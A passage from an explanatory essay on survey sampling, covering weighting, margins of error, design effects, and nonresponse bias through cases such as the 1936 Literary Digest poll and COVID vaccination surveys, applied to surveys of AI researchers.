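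> weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Younger members are 50% of the association and 80% of the sample, so each of their replies counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. An older member's reply counts as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Replies in favour | 1,120 (70%) | 120 (30%) | 1,240 (62%) |
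| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| Replies after weighting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| In favour after weighting | 700 | 300 | 1,000 (50%) |

The unweighted estimate is 62%. Multiplying each group's result by its share of the membership gives a weighted estimate of 50% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%). Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 400 people's responses now carry half the weight.

Weighting each reply by one divided by that person's chance of being in the sample gives the same figure. Younger members replied at a rate of 32% and older ones at 8%, so their weights are 3.125 and 12.5, the same one-to-four ratio as before. In a probability sample where everyone replies, the organisers know these chances because they set them. In a survey of volunteers, researchers have to estimate them from traits such as age, as Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonprobability Samples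 for Small Area Estimation*. Estimating them from age alone means assuming that everyone in an age group is equally likely to reply, whatever they think about the fee.

So the weighted figure of 50% is right only if, within each age group, the members who didn't reply favour a higher fee at the same rate as those who did. Suppose instead that only half of the 3,400 younger members who didn't reply, and a tenth of the 4,600 older ones, want a higher fee. Adding these 1,700 and 460 people to the 1,240 who replied in favour gives 3,400 supporters, or 34% of the association. The unweighted estimate would then be 28 points too high, and the weighted one 16. The association's officers would have the same 2,000 questionnaires whether or not the weighted figure was right. Kawano and colleagues make the general point that the correlation between being in a sample and giving a particular answer can't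 be worked out from the sample alone.

Weighting does not help at all with the question about the conference, because both age groups already have their correct share of the replies. Every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 75%, with the full error of 25 points. The officers might do better by weighting on past attendance, if they think of it, if they have attendance figures for the whole membership, and if attendance is connected both with replying and with opinions about the conference. But many of the differences that matter are never recorded. When a pollster describes a sample as "weighted to be representative", the claim covers the features used in the weighting, and for anything else it depends on the assumption about people who did not reply.

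### Studies that do without it

Some scientists think representativeness is overvalued. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, complained that epidemiologists exalt it "along with motherhood, apple pie and statistical significance". Immunologists who experiment on hamsters want animals that are as alike as possible, rather than a typical cross-section, so that any difference between treated and untreated animals must come from the treatment.

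Rothman (2014) argued in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* that a pollster extrapolates from a sample to the population it came from, whereas a scientist tries to make a correct statement about how nature works, which depends more on a sound comparison than on typical subjects. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking and mortality among male British doctors, who differed from the world's smokers in sex, class, nationality and much else, but other scientists rightly considered the findings broadly applicable.

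Rothman went further and argued that a representative sample can be a handicap. Suppose a drug may work differently in patients over 80, who make up 4% of all patients. A representative sample of 500 would include about 20 of them, too few to tell whether it does. A sample of 500 split evenly among five age groups, one of them the over-80s, would include 100.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, reply that this treats two purposes as one. The evenly spread sample is better for learning how the drug's effect changes with age, but worse for predicting the average effect among actual patients, because a fifth of the sample is over 80 and only 4% of patients are. Researchers could correct for that by weighting if they knew the ages of all patients, but often nobody knows how the features that change an effect are distributed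 in the population. They add that a sample used to predict an average effect has to match the population only on features that could alter that effect.

Relying on volunteers can also bias a causal comparison. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study may be fitter and richer than other heavy drinkers, which would make alcohol look safer than it is. Rothman's argument therefore works best where researchers control the exposure, as with hamsters, or have good reason to think that joining the study is unrelated to the causes of the disease.

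Hardly anyone disputes that representativeness matters for opinion polls. Even Rothman and colleagues accepted that it may be essential for them. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agreed with their overall case but called representativeness "critical" for studies that measure how frequent something is. A study like UK Biobank, which recruited only about 5.5% of the people it approached, can be valuable for comparing people with different habits, but the share of its volunteers who smoke is a poor guide to the share of Britons who do.

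The proportion of AI researchers who hold some view is a frequency of this kind, so Rothman's argument does not justify an unrepresentative survey of them. It does apply when a survey tests the effect of a question's wording. If organisers give two wordings to randomly chosen halves of their respondents, the difference between the halves' answers shows how the wording affected those people, even if they are unrepresentative. The effect could be larger or smaller among other researchers.

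A survey can use AI researchers as judges of the technology or as a sample of their field, and the two roles may call for different people. From 1862 an American farming magazine, and soon afterwards the Department of Agriculture, collected crop estimates from volunteers in each area. According to Chasalow and Levy, the organisers wanted reporters with exceptionally good judgement about their neighbours' fields as well as their own, and did not mind that such people were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. Each farm now had to represent others, so the reporters' unusual ability became a drawback, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling. Similarly, a few people with a good record of forecasting might predict the future of AI better than a cross-section of the field would, but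 their answers could not show what the field as a whole believes.

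## How much does a larger sample help?

Random selection protects a sample from bias, but the sample can still differ from the population by chance. A larger sample tends to differ less, and we can calculate how much less with simple algebra.

Suppose a share p of a population supports some proposal, and investigators draw n people at random. Count each supporter as 1 and everyone else as 0, so that the average of all the 1s and 0s in the population is p. A single draw misses that average by 1 − p if it finds a supporter, which happens with probability p, and by p if it doesn't. The average squared miss, which statisticians call the variance, is

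> p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent draws add up, so the total of n draws has a variance of np(1 − p). The sample's share is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one:

> standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of large random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, p. Newspapers print this distance as the margin of error. Pollsters don't know p, so they calculate the margin from the sample's own share, or from 0.5, which gives the largest possible margin. The last row of the table uses the number of people who answered the 2023 ESPAI.

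| Sample size | 95% margin at p = 0.5 | Where 95% of samples fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.6 points | 30.4% to 69.6% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 40.2% to 59.8% |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 45.1% to 54.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 2,778 | 1.9 points | 48.1% to 51.9% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Going from 25 people to 100 takes 75 more interviews and cuts the margin by almost ten points. Halving ESPAI's 1.9-point margin would take another 8,334 respondents and cut it by less than one point.

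Few ESPAI results rest on all 2,778 respondents, though. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put most questions to a random subset to keep the questionnaire short, as they explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI, 774 about FAOL, and around 250 about each of 39 narrower tasks. For the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question, samples of those sizes would give margins of 2.4, 3.5 and 6.2 points. One question about human extinction had 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023, an increase that would cut the margin from 8.0 points to 2.7.

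A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average view, even when people disagree as much as before. The confidence band around the average HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not converging predictions. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many answers, so it estimated the average about twice as precisely, but individual researchers still disagreed by decades.

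### The size of the population

As with Williams's count of matching samples, the size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The formula for the standard error is exact if investigators put each person back before drawing the next, so that every draw faces the same odds. If they don't, each draw slightly depletes the population, and the standard error needs to be multiplied by the finite population correction, where N is the population's size:

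> √((N − n)/(N − 1))

A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points whether the population is a million or 100,000. The margin falls to 2.9 points in a population of 10,000 and to 2.2 in one of 2,000, where the sample includes half the population.

AI researchers are a small enough group for the correction to have some effect. The 2023 ESPAI had working email addresses for 18,459 people. If its respondents had been drawn at random from this group, the correction would reduce the margin from 1.9 points to 1.7.

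### What unequal weights cost

To measure how much precision weighting costs, survey statisticians use the design effect, which Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define as the variance of a result under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a survey of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.25 is only as precise as a simple random sample of 800. (This covers chance error only. The bias-adjusted effective sample size is a different measure that also counts bias.)

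The statistician Leslie Kish published a simple formula in 1965 for the part of the design effect that comes from unequal weights. If w is a respondent's weight and w̄ the average weight, then

> design effect = 1 + (1/n) Σ (w − w̄)² / w̄²

In the association's survey about its membership fee, 1,600 younger members had a weight of 0.625 and 400 older ones had a weight of 2.5, so the average weight was 1. The squared differences from 1 are about 0.14 for each younger member and 2.25 for each older one, which total 225 and 900 for the two groups. Dividing the combined total of 1,125 by 2,000 and adding 1 gives a design effect of 1.56. The 2,000 weighted replies are therefore about as precise as 1,280 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.2 percentage points to 2.7.

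Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it can exaggerate the loss of precision. In this survey, 70% of one age group favoured the fee and only 30% of the other did, so fixing each group's share of the total removes some of the chance variation. A direct calculation gives a design effect of 1.31 and an effective sample of about 1,520.

Kish's formula can indicate that unequal weights reduce precision when they actually improve it. Zipf and Valliant sampled 50 mental health organisations to estimate total spending, giving those with more beds a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.3, which would make the sample only as precise as a simple random sample of about eight. But bigger organisations also spend more, and a formula that accounts for this gave 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 70. Neyman's rule of sampling more heavily from strata with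 more variation also produces unequal weights that improve precision.

Pew Research Center (2025) recruits a panel of American adults by randomly sampling home addresses, then weights their answers by gender, race, education, party and other factors. It gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for 5,410 panel members who took a survey in August 2024. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.3 points, so the 5,410 answers are about as precise as 3,750 from a simple random sample.

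### The law of small numbers

Even people who know the square-root formula tend to trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine an experimenter who has tested 20 subjects and found a statistically significant result supporting a theory, with z = 2.23. (The z-score is the observed effect divided by its standard error. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large.) The psychologists were asked how likely it was that ten more subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on a test that counts only effects in the predicted direction.

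The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable answer is about 48%. Only nine of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%. If the true effect is as large as the one in the first experiment, a group half the size will on average produce a z of 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The second test needs a z of at least 1.645 to be significant, so it will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people expect a random sample to resemble its population in every important way, however small the sample is. Under the law of large numbers, very large random samples will closely resemble their population. People behave as if a "law of small numbers" made the same true of small samples.

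People also expect later draws to cancel out an unusual early one. Tversky and Kahneman asked about a random sample of 50 children from a city where the average IQ is 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. Many people expect the sample to average 100. The right answer is 101, because the other 49 children should average 100 and the first child's extra 50 points are spread over all 50. Later draws dilute an early error but don't reverse it. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is typically about 5 away from half, which is 5% of the tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is typically about 50 away, which is only 0.5%.

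Another of their questions concerned a student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals. Respondents typically advised repeating the experiment with 20 more. They were then told that the second group had shown an effect in the same direction, which was not significant but was about as strong as anyone could expect from 20 animals. The most popular advice was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. Chance could easily have produced that difference, so the student would probably have been "explaining noise".

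The audience of mathematical psychologists did no better than the general one, although Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that either was representative. Later experiments support their account. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) gave people incentives to answer well and found that participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced but underestimated how close large samples come to an even split. They therefore put too much trust in small samples and too little in large ones.

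### Small groups inside large surveys

A survey can have thousands of respondents and still include too few from a particular group to estimate that group's views precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a kind of survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. It had 272 participants, of whom nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government. If six of nine company employees chosen at random held some view, the share among all such employees could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. A comparison between the company and government groups could easily miss a difference of 40 percentage points.

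The 2023 ESPAI has a milder form of the same problem. Grace and colleagues tested whether heavily cited researchers expect HLMI at different dates from less cited ones. They compared four groups, ordered by citation count, of 53, 56, 63 and 57 researchers, and found no significant effect.

How large a difference could such groups miss? The variance of a difference between two independent groups is the sum of their variances, so the standard error for two proportions near 50% is

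> √(0.25 × (1/53 + 1/57)) ≈ 0.095

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 18.7 points. Suppose that 60% of the least cited group and 45% of the most cited expected HLMI by 2050. That gap of 15 points would not be significant. The 95% interval for the true gap would run from about three points in the opposite direction to 33 points in this one. It includes zero, so there may be no difference, but it also includes differences that anyone would call large. "Not significant" means only that the data have not ruled out zero. (ESPAI compared forecast dates and not proportions, so the 19 points are a guide to how coarse such a comparison is, not a re-analysis.)

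A true difference of 19 points would still go undetected about half the time, since a sample is as likely to understate it as to overstate it. Tversky and Kahneman describe a psychologist who overlooks this. He expects a correlation of 0.35 and recruits 33 subjects, just enough to make a correlation of that size significant. Even if he is right about the correlation, he has a 50% chance of missing it. The true difference between the citation groups would have to be about 26 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it.

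Statistically significant differences between small groups also tend to be exaggerated. If the true gap between two groups of this size were five points, only an observed gap of about 19 points or more would be significant, so any significant finding would overstate the true gap almost fourfold or have the wrong sign.

ESPAI's regional groups were far larger than the citation groups. Grace and colleagues compared 624 respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia with 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere. A difference in proportions of just over six percentage points between the Asian and North American groups would be statistically significant. The Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others combined. An equally large gap between the citation groups might well have gone undetected, so these two results don't show that a researcher's region matters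 and seniority does not.

The same caution applies to small surveys as a whole. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about threats to human survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The sample included only 32 AI experts. Grace and colleagues report that these experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%.

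The top of that interval is about 20 times the bottom. Karger and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the median varies across them. With so few experts and such varied answers, replacing a handful of people could change the median a great deal. The interval also includes the nuclear and biological experts' median of 2% and the 4.75% of general specialists in existential risk, so ranking the three groups would be rash. ESPAI's 5% falls inside it too, although that survey's question was different.

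The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an interval from 0.10% to 0.75%, which slightly overlaps the AI experts' interval. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so to tell whether the groups differ, a reader needs an interval for the difference itself.

### What the margin leaves out

Pew's 1.6-point margin of error, like any other, covers only chance variation from random sampling. In August 2024, 91% of the panel members Pew sampled replied, but the response rate is 3% when Pew also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin does not include any bias from this nonresponse.

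The margin of error assumes a random sample, which surveys of experts often lack. For its 2024 survey of 1,013 AI experts, Pew Research Center compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences. It left their answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI experts, as they do that of American adults. The formula gives a margin of 3.1 points for a sample of 1,013, but that margin would apply only if the experts had been drawn at random from that whole population.

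The woman at the unstirred urn could also calculate a margin of error. Of her 400 balls from the top layer, 26% were black, and the formula gives a margin of 4.3 points either way. She would therefore report a figure between 22% and 30%, although the true share was 60%.

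## Why can a very large sample be further from the truth than a small one?

The best-known real case of a large but unrepresentative sample is the 1936 presidential poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine that had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. The magazine mailed out about ten million mock ballots. It took the addresses mainly from telephone directories and car registration lists, and the rest from club rosters, voter rolls and city directories. Nearly 2.4 million people returned their ballots. The final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (reproduced by History Matters), put the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, ahead of President Franklin Roosevelt. The editors printed the figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

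Roosevelt won 62.5% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, but the cards had given him 42.9%, an error of 19.6 percentage points. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of less than 0.07 points. (Some accounts say the magazine gave Landon 57% and others say 54%. The lower figure is his share with minor candidates included, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer explain in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*.) The pollster George Gallup surveyed about 50,000 people and correctly forecast Roosevelt's victory, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*. He also predicted the magazine's figure to within about a point, using a sample of only 3,000. Even a random sample of 100 voters would have put Roosevelt ahead more than 99% of the time.

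The magazine had made the same kind of error in 1928. Chance and colleagues compared its polls with the official results and found that it had overestimated the Republican share in every state that year, by about seven points on average. The Republican, Herbert Hoover, won so easily that the magazine still predicted the winner correctly. In 1936 it again overestimated the Republican share in every state, this time by an average of 17 points.

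### The mailing list or the missing replies?

Gallup blamed the mailing list. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were better off than most and voted Republican. Many textbooks still give this explanation. In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) tested it with a Gallup poll from May 1937, in which interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received one of the magazine's cards, and whether they had returned it. After adjusting the answers to match known totals, Lusinchi found that 54% of those who owned a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt, and that Landon led only among people who owned both.

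Of the people to whom the magazine had sent cards, Lusinchi estimated that 56.6% backed Roosevelt. If they had all replied, the poll would have named the right winner. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. The error therefore divides into two parts:

- coverage error from the mailing list: 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points;
- nonresponse bias: 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points.

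The exact split is uncertain. In 1988 the political scientist Peverill Squire made a rough calculation from the same Gallup poll and attributed 11 points to the list and seven to nonresponse. Gallup's interviewers chose people to fill quotas rather than at random. Only 764 of those they questioned had received a card, and 64% of these said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi had to correct for this. He worked out a correction for people who had replied and, lacking a better one, also used it for those who had not.

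Both analyses agree that most people on the list supported Roosevelt. Some other evidence doesn't depend on Gallup's interviewers. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the magazine sent ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, and the editors said the results matched the national ones. Its reliance on telephone and car owners can hardly explain the results in those cities. In Chicago, only one in five of the voters polled replied, and most of those who did were Republicans.

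### An exact formula for the error

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to divide any error of this kind into three factors. His paper *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) begins with a question that government agencies had started to ask. Should they trust a survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate more than a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population?

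The symbols are those of the earlier calculation for random draws: n people out of N are in the sample, zᵢ is person i's value, and rᵢ is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for the rest. Write "avg" for an average over the whole population. The sample's average is then

> Σ rᵢzᵢ / Σ rᵢ = avg(rz) / avg(r)

Subtracting the population's average, avg(z), gives the error:

> error = [avg(rz) − avg(r) × avg(z)] / avg(r)

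The expression in square brackets is the covariance of r and z, which is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the sample. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. Call the standard deviation of z σ. Since r is 1 for a share f = n/N of the population and 0 for everyone else, its average is f and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

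> error = ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)) / f = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

This is an identity, so it holds for every sample, however somebody collected it. The only condition is that the recorded answers are true.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the sample correlates with the value being studied, and its sign gives the direction of the error. The second factor shrinks as the amount of data grows, reaching zero when the sample includes everyone. The third, σ, measures how much people differ in the value being studied and is zero if they are all alike. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of people who would answer yes, and it stays close to 0.5 when p is between 40% and 60%.

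The unstirred urn is small enough to check by hand. The woman drew 400 balls from the top layer and found 26% black when the true share was 60%. The second factor is √(9,600/400), or 4.9, and σ is 0.49, so the correlation must be −0.14:

> −0.14 × 4.9 × 0.49 ≈ −0.34

If she takes out all 2,000 balls in the top layer, the second factor falls to 2. But the correlation strengthens to −0.36, because the sample is now exactly the top layer, and the error rises from 34 points to 35. More data reduces the error if the correlation stays the same, but we can't assume it will.

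For the *Literary Digest*, with about 45.6 million people voting, the correlation comes to about −0.09.

### Why the size of the population matters again

In a random sample the correlation is not exactly zero, because chance will connect membership with almost anything a little. The standard error from the previous section, with its correction for the size of the population, gives the typical size of that connection. Its square must equal the average square of Meng's formula:

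> σ²/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) = E[ρ²] × (N − n)/n × σ²

The other terms cancel, leaving E[ρ²] = 1/(N − 1). The correlation in a random sample is therefore typically about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for the urn with 10,000 balls and less than 0.0001 for the 140 million Americans who voted in 2016. As a population grows, the correlation shrinks about as fast as √(N − n) grows, so a random sample's accuracy hardly changes.

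With volunteers there is nothing to make the correlation shrink. If people who hold a certain view are a little less willing to answer questions, they will not become more willing because they live in a bigger country. Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives

> error / standard error = ρ × √(N − 1)

Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. The table applies it to surveys with a correlation of 0.005 that reach 1% of an evenly divided population. Meng found a negative correlation of about this size between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large 2016 election survey. The last row uses the number of Americans eligible to vote that year.

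| Population | Sample | Actual error | Reported 95% margin | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 points | 9.8 points | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 points | 1.0 point | 5 |
| 231,557,000 | 2.3 million | 2.5 points | 0.06 points | 76 |

The error is the same in every row. In the smallest population, chance variation would hide it, but in the largest, the pollster's interval has practically no chance of including the truth. The extra data makes the pollster far more confident in an equally inaccurate estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

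A correlation of 0.005 is also larger than it seems, because in a 1% sample of an evenly divided population, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, even if everyone in the sample is on the same side.

To express the damage in more familiar terms, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error. This is the bias-adjusted effective sample size. Unless it is a large part of the population, it is approximately

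> effective sample size ≈ n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

The data on the 2.3 million people in the last row are worth about as much as a random sample of 400. With a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would also be worth no more than a random sample of 400. With the same correlation, the 80% dataset in the agencies' question would be worth a random sample of 1,600. A random sample of 1% of a large country would be worth far more if everyone replied, but with a 60% response rate, the comparison depends on the survey's own correlation.

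If we know the actual error of a large survey, we can estimate its effective sample size by dividing the population variance, σ², by the square of the error, because chance contributes almost nothing to the error of a sample that large. For the *Literary Digest* this gives 0.234/0.196², or about six, so the magazine's two million cards were about as informative as six voters chosen at random.

### Three surveys of American vaccination

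During the COVID-19 pandemic, several organisations asked Americans every week or two whether they had been vaccinated, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected official counts of doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used those counts to check three surveys' estimates of the share of adults who had received a first dose.

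The largest survey, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, invited a random selection of Facebook's active users and got about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey got about 75,000 in each round. It sampled households for which the bureau had a mobile number or an email address, roughly 81% of those on its master list. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed only about 1,000 people at a time. Ipsos had recruited them by post from a random sample of addresses, and it supplied tablets and internet access to those without internet at home.

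All three surveys overestimated uptake, and by mid-May 2021 the two large ones were much further from the truth. The margins of error below use the surveys' sizes and the design effects that Bradley and colleagues report, for a true share near 50%. The last column uses the shortcut.

| Survey | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | 95% margin | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points | ±0.24 points | 9 |
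| Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points | ±0.8 points | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4.2 points | ±3.3 points | 140 |

The Facebook survey's full interval was less than half a point wide, and the official figure was about 70 margins away from its centre. Axios-Ipsos had an interval more than six points wide. Its error in mid-May was somewhat larger than its margin, but over the whole period its intervals included the official figure in ten rounds out of 11. (Chance plays a real part in the error of a survey this small, so 140 is only a rough figure.)

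How strong a connection between being vaccinated and answering the survey would produce a 17-point error? There were about 255 million American adults, so the second factor in Meng's formula is √((255,000,000 − 250,000)/250,000), or about 32. With σ at about 0.5,

> ρ = 0.17 / (32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.011

Allowing for the Facebook survey's unequal weights reduces this to about 0.009. If half the country had received a dose, and all 250,000 respondents came from that half, the correlation would be 0.031. The survey's correlation was about a third of that maximum, although researchers would normally ignore a correlation of 0.01 between two traits. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's effective sample size had already fallen below ten in April.

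The error arose partly because the Facebook sample, even after weighting, underrepresented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the large surveys also had too few rural residents, and perhaps the wrong mix of Democrats and Republicans.

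They also tried weighting a March round of Axios-Ipsos by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey in effect did. The Axios-Ipsos estimate was then two points too high, while Facebook's for the same period was 11 points too high. So its accuracy owed more to careful recruitment than to weighting. But two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure, so a smaller sample did not guarantee accuracy.

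Recruitment also affects which population N refers to. If a sampling frame leaves out people who differ from the rest, the bias enters at the first stage, and N is all 255 million adults, whose square root is about 16,000. If the organisers draw a fair sample and the only problem is that some people don't reply, N is the number invited. Axios-Ipsos got about 1,000 responses at a response rate of about 50%, so its N could be as low as 2,000, with a square root of about 45, and the same correlation would then cause far less error.

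### What the survey was for

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. But they had designed the survey to detect sudden rises in symptoms in particular cities and counties, which takes tens of thousands of responses a day, rather than to estimate a national percentage. A biased survey can still detect these rises if its bias stays roughly constant or changes slowly.

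Reinhart and Tibshirani's best example was the ranking of states by vaccination rate, which a government might use to decide where to send help. The earlier version of the analysis had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, which is too few people to rank 50 states. They simulated random samples to find how many people would be needed to rank the states as accurately as their survey had. It took nearly 4,000 for 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by summer. The survey's agreement with the official ranking improved a great deal between March and May, although the data defect correlation was getting worse.

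They also objected that the measure mixes two kinds of error. Bradley and colleagues calculated it from the total error, which includes false answers. If unvaccinated people claim to have had a dose, the estimate rises even if the sample is perfect. Bradley and colleagues agree that the figure is then no longer strictly a correlation, but they maintain that the effective sample size remains valid because it depends only on the total error. Reinhart and Tibshirani think it is unclear what the figure then means or how anyone could use it to improve a survey. The distinction between the two kinds of error matters in practice because better recruitment does not correct false answers.

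Reinhart and Tibshirani are surely right that an effective sample size belongs to a particular question, not to a whole survey. Their defence of using surveys to track trends is weaker for vaccination, because the bias was not constant. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. This could have happened even if people's response habits stayed the same. Vaccination depended mostly on eligibility early in the year and later on who wanted the vaccine, and those who wanted it may always have been more willing to answer surveys.

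Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that a Facebook survey in India with about 25,000 responses a week overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, giving it a median effective sample size of two. Only 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and three quarters of those users were men. A telephone survey based on a probability sample of about 2,700 people did better but was still off by 14 points, with a median effective sample size of nine. The Facebook data had larger effective sample sizes for changes over time, and for the gap between women and men in the United States, than for the overall rate, because a bias that affects two figures equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

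### German vaccinations and an American election

German surveys of vaccination were also inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official vaccination records. For adults under 60, the confidence interval missed the official rate in 29 of 34 surveys, whereas chance alone would have produced about two misses. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. For people aged 60 and over, 37 of 50 surveys missed, with a median error of 6.2 points.

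The earliest surveys mostly underestimated vaccination rates, probably because the first people offered a dose, such as care home residents, were hard to reach. Once everyone was eligible, most surveys overestimated the rates. Using the bias measured in March to correct a September survey would therefore have made the estimate worse.

Among adults under 60, the most accurate surveys were probability samples that let people reply in more than one way, for example by post or online, and their average error was four points. Surveys of online volunteers varied most in accuracy, and a few were very accurate. Weighting improved 18 of 23 surveys in this age group but reduced the average error only from 11 points to nine. Some of the apparent error may come from the official records, since von Glasenapp notes that doctors did not report every dose. Some people may also have falsely claimed to be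 vaccinated, as an experiment in Germany suggested.

Elections provide a firmer check, because officials count every vote. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Its organisers had built a miniature of the country, much as Kiaer recommended, by matching each adult drawn from a census survey with the most similar person in the polling company YouGov's pool of respondents. The sample still contained too few Trump voters. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between being in the sample and voting for Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016.

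Chooi also calculated an effective sample size for each state's estimate of Trump's share, before any weighting. The survey had 4,222 respondents in Texas and 88 in Wyoming, but these samples were worth 19 and 17 people drawn at random. In no state was the figure higher than 22. This is what Meng's formula predicts when the correlation and the share of people sampled are about the same everywhere. (These figures count all respondents, including some who did not vote. When Chooi counted only confirmed voters, Trump's share was still too low, but the errors no longer grew with the size of the state in the way Meng's law predicts.)

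The organisers later weighted the data to match the election result, which largely removed the bias but could not have helped to forecast the election. Chooi tried a correction that a pollster could have made beforehand, which assumed that the correlation would be the same as in 2016. It reduced the typical error in Trump's state shares from 13 points to 5. It worked because the correlations were similar in the two elections, which had the same Republican candidate.

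### The need for an outside count

In each of these cases, people could calculate the correlation only because an official count existed. Nobody could estimate it from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has r = 1, and a correlation needs people with r = 0 for comparison. Meng points out that this must be so, because otherwise anyone could use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it without knowing anything about how people got into the sample.

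Officials count votes and doses, but nobody has a count of what all AI researchers believe about the future of their field. Without a count, researchers can assume a range of correlations, perhaps taken from similar surveys, and see how far each would move the result. Taking them from other surveys relies on those surveys being similar enough, and the German reversal shows why that is risky to assume. Bradley and colleagues argue that if a survey gets one question wrong, every other answer is suspect until someone gives a reason to think it unaffected. Getting one question right is only weak evidence that the other answers are right, because a sample can match the population on one feature and not on another.

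## Whose opinions have the surveys of AI experts sampled?

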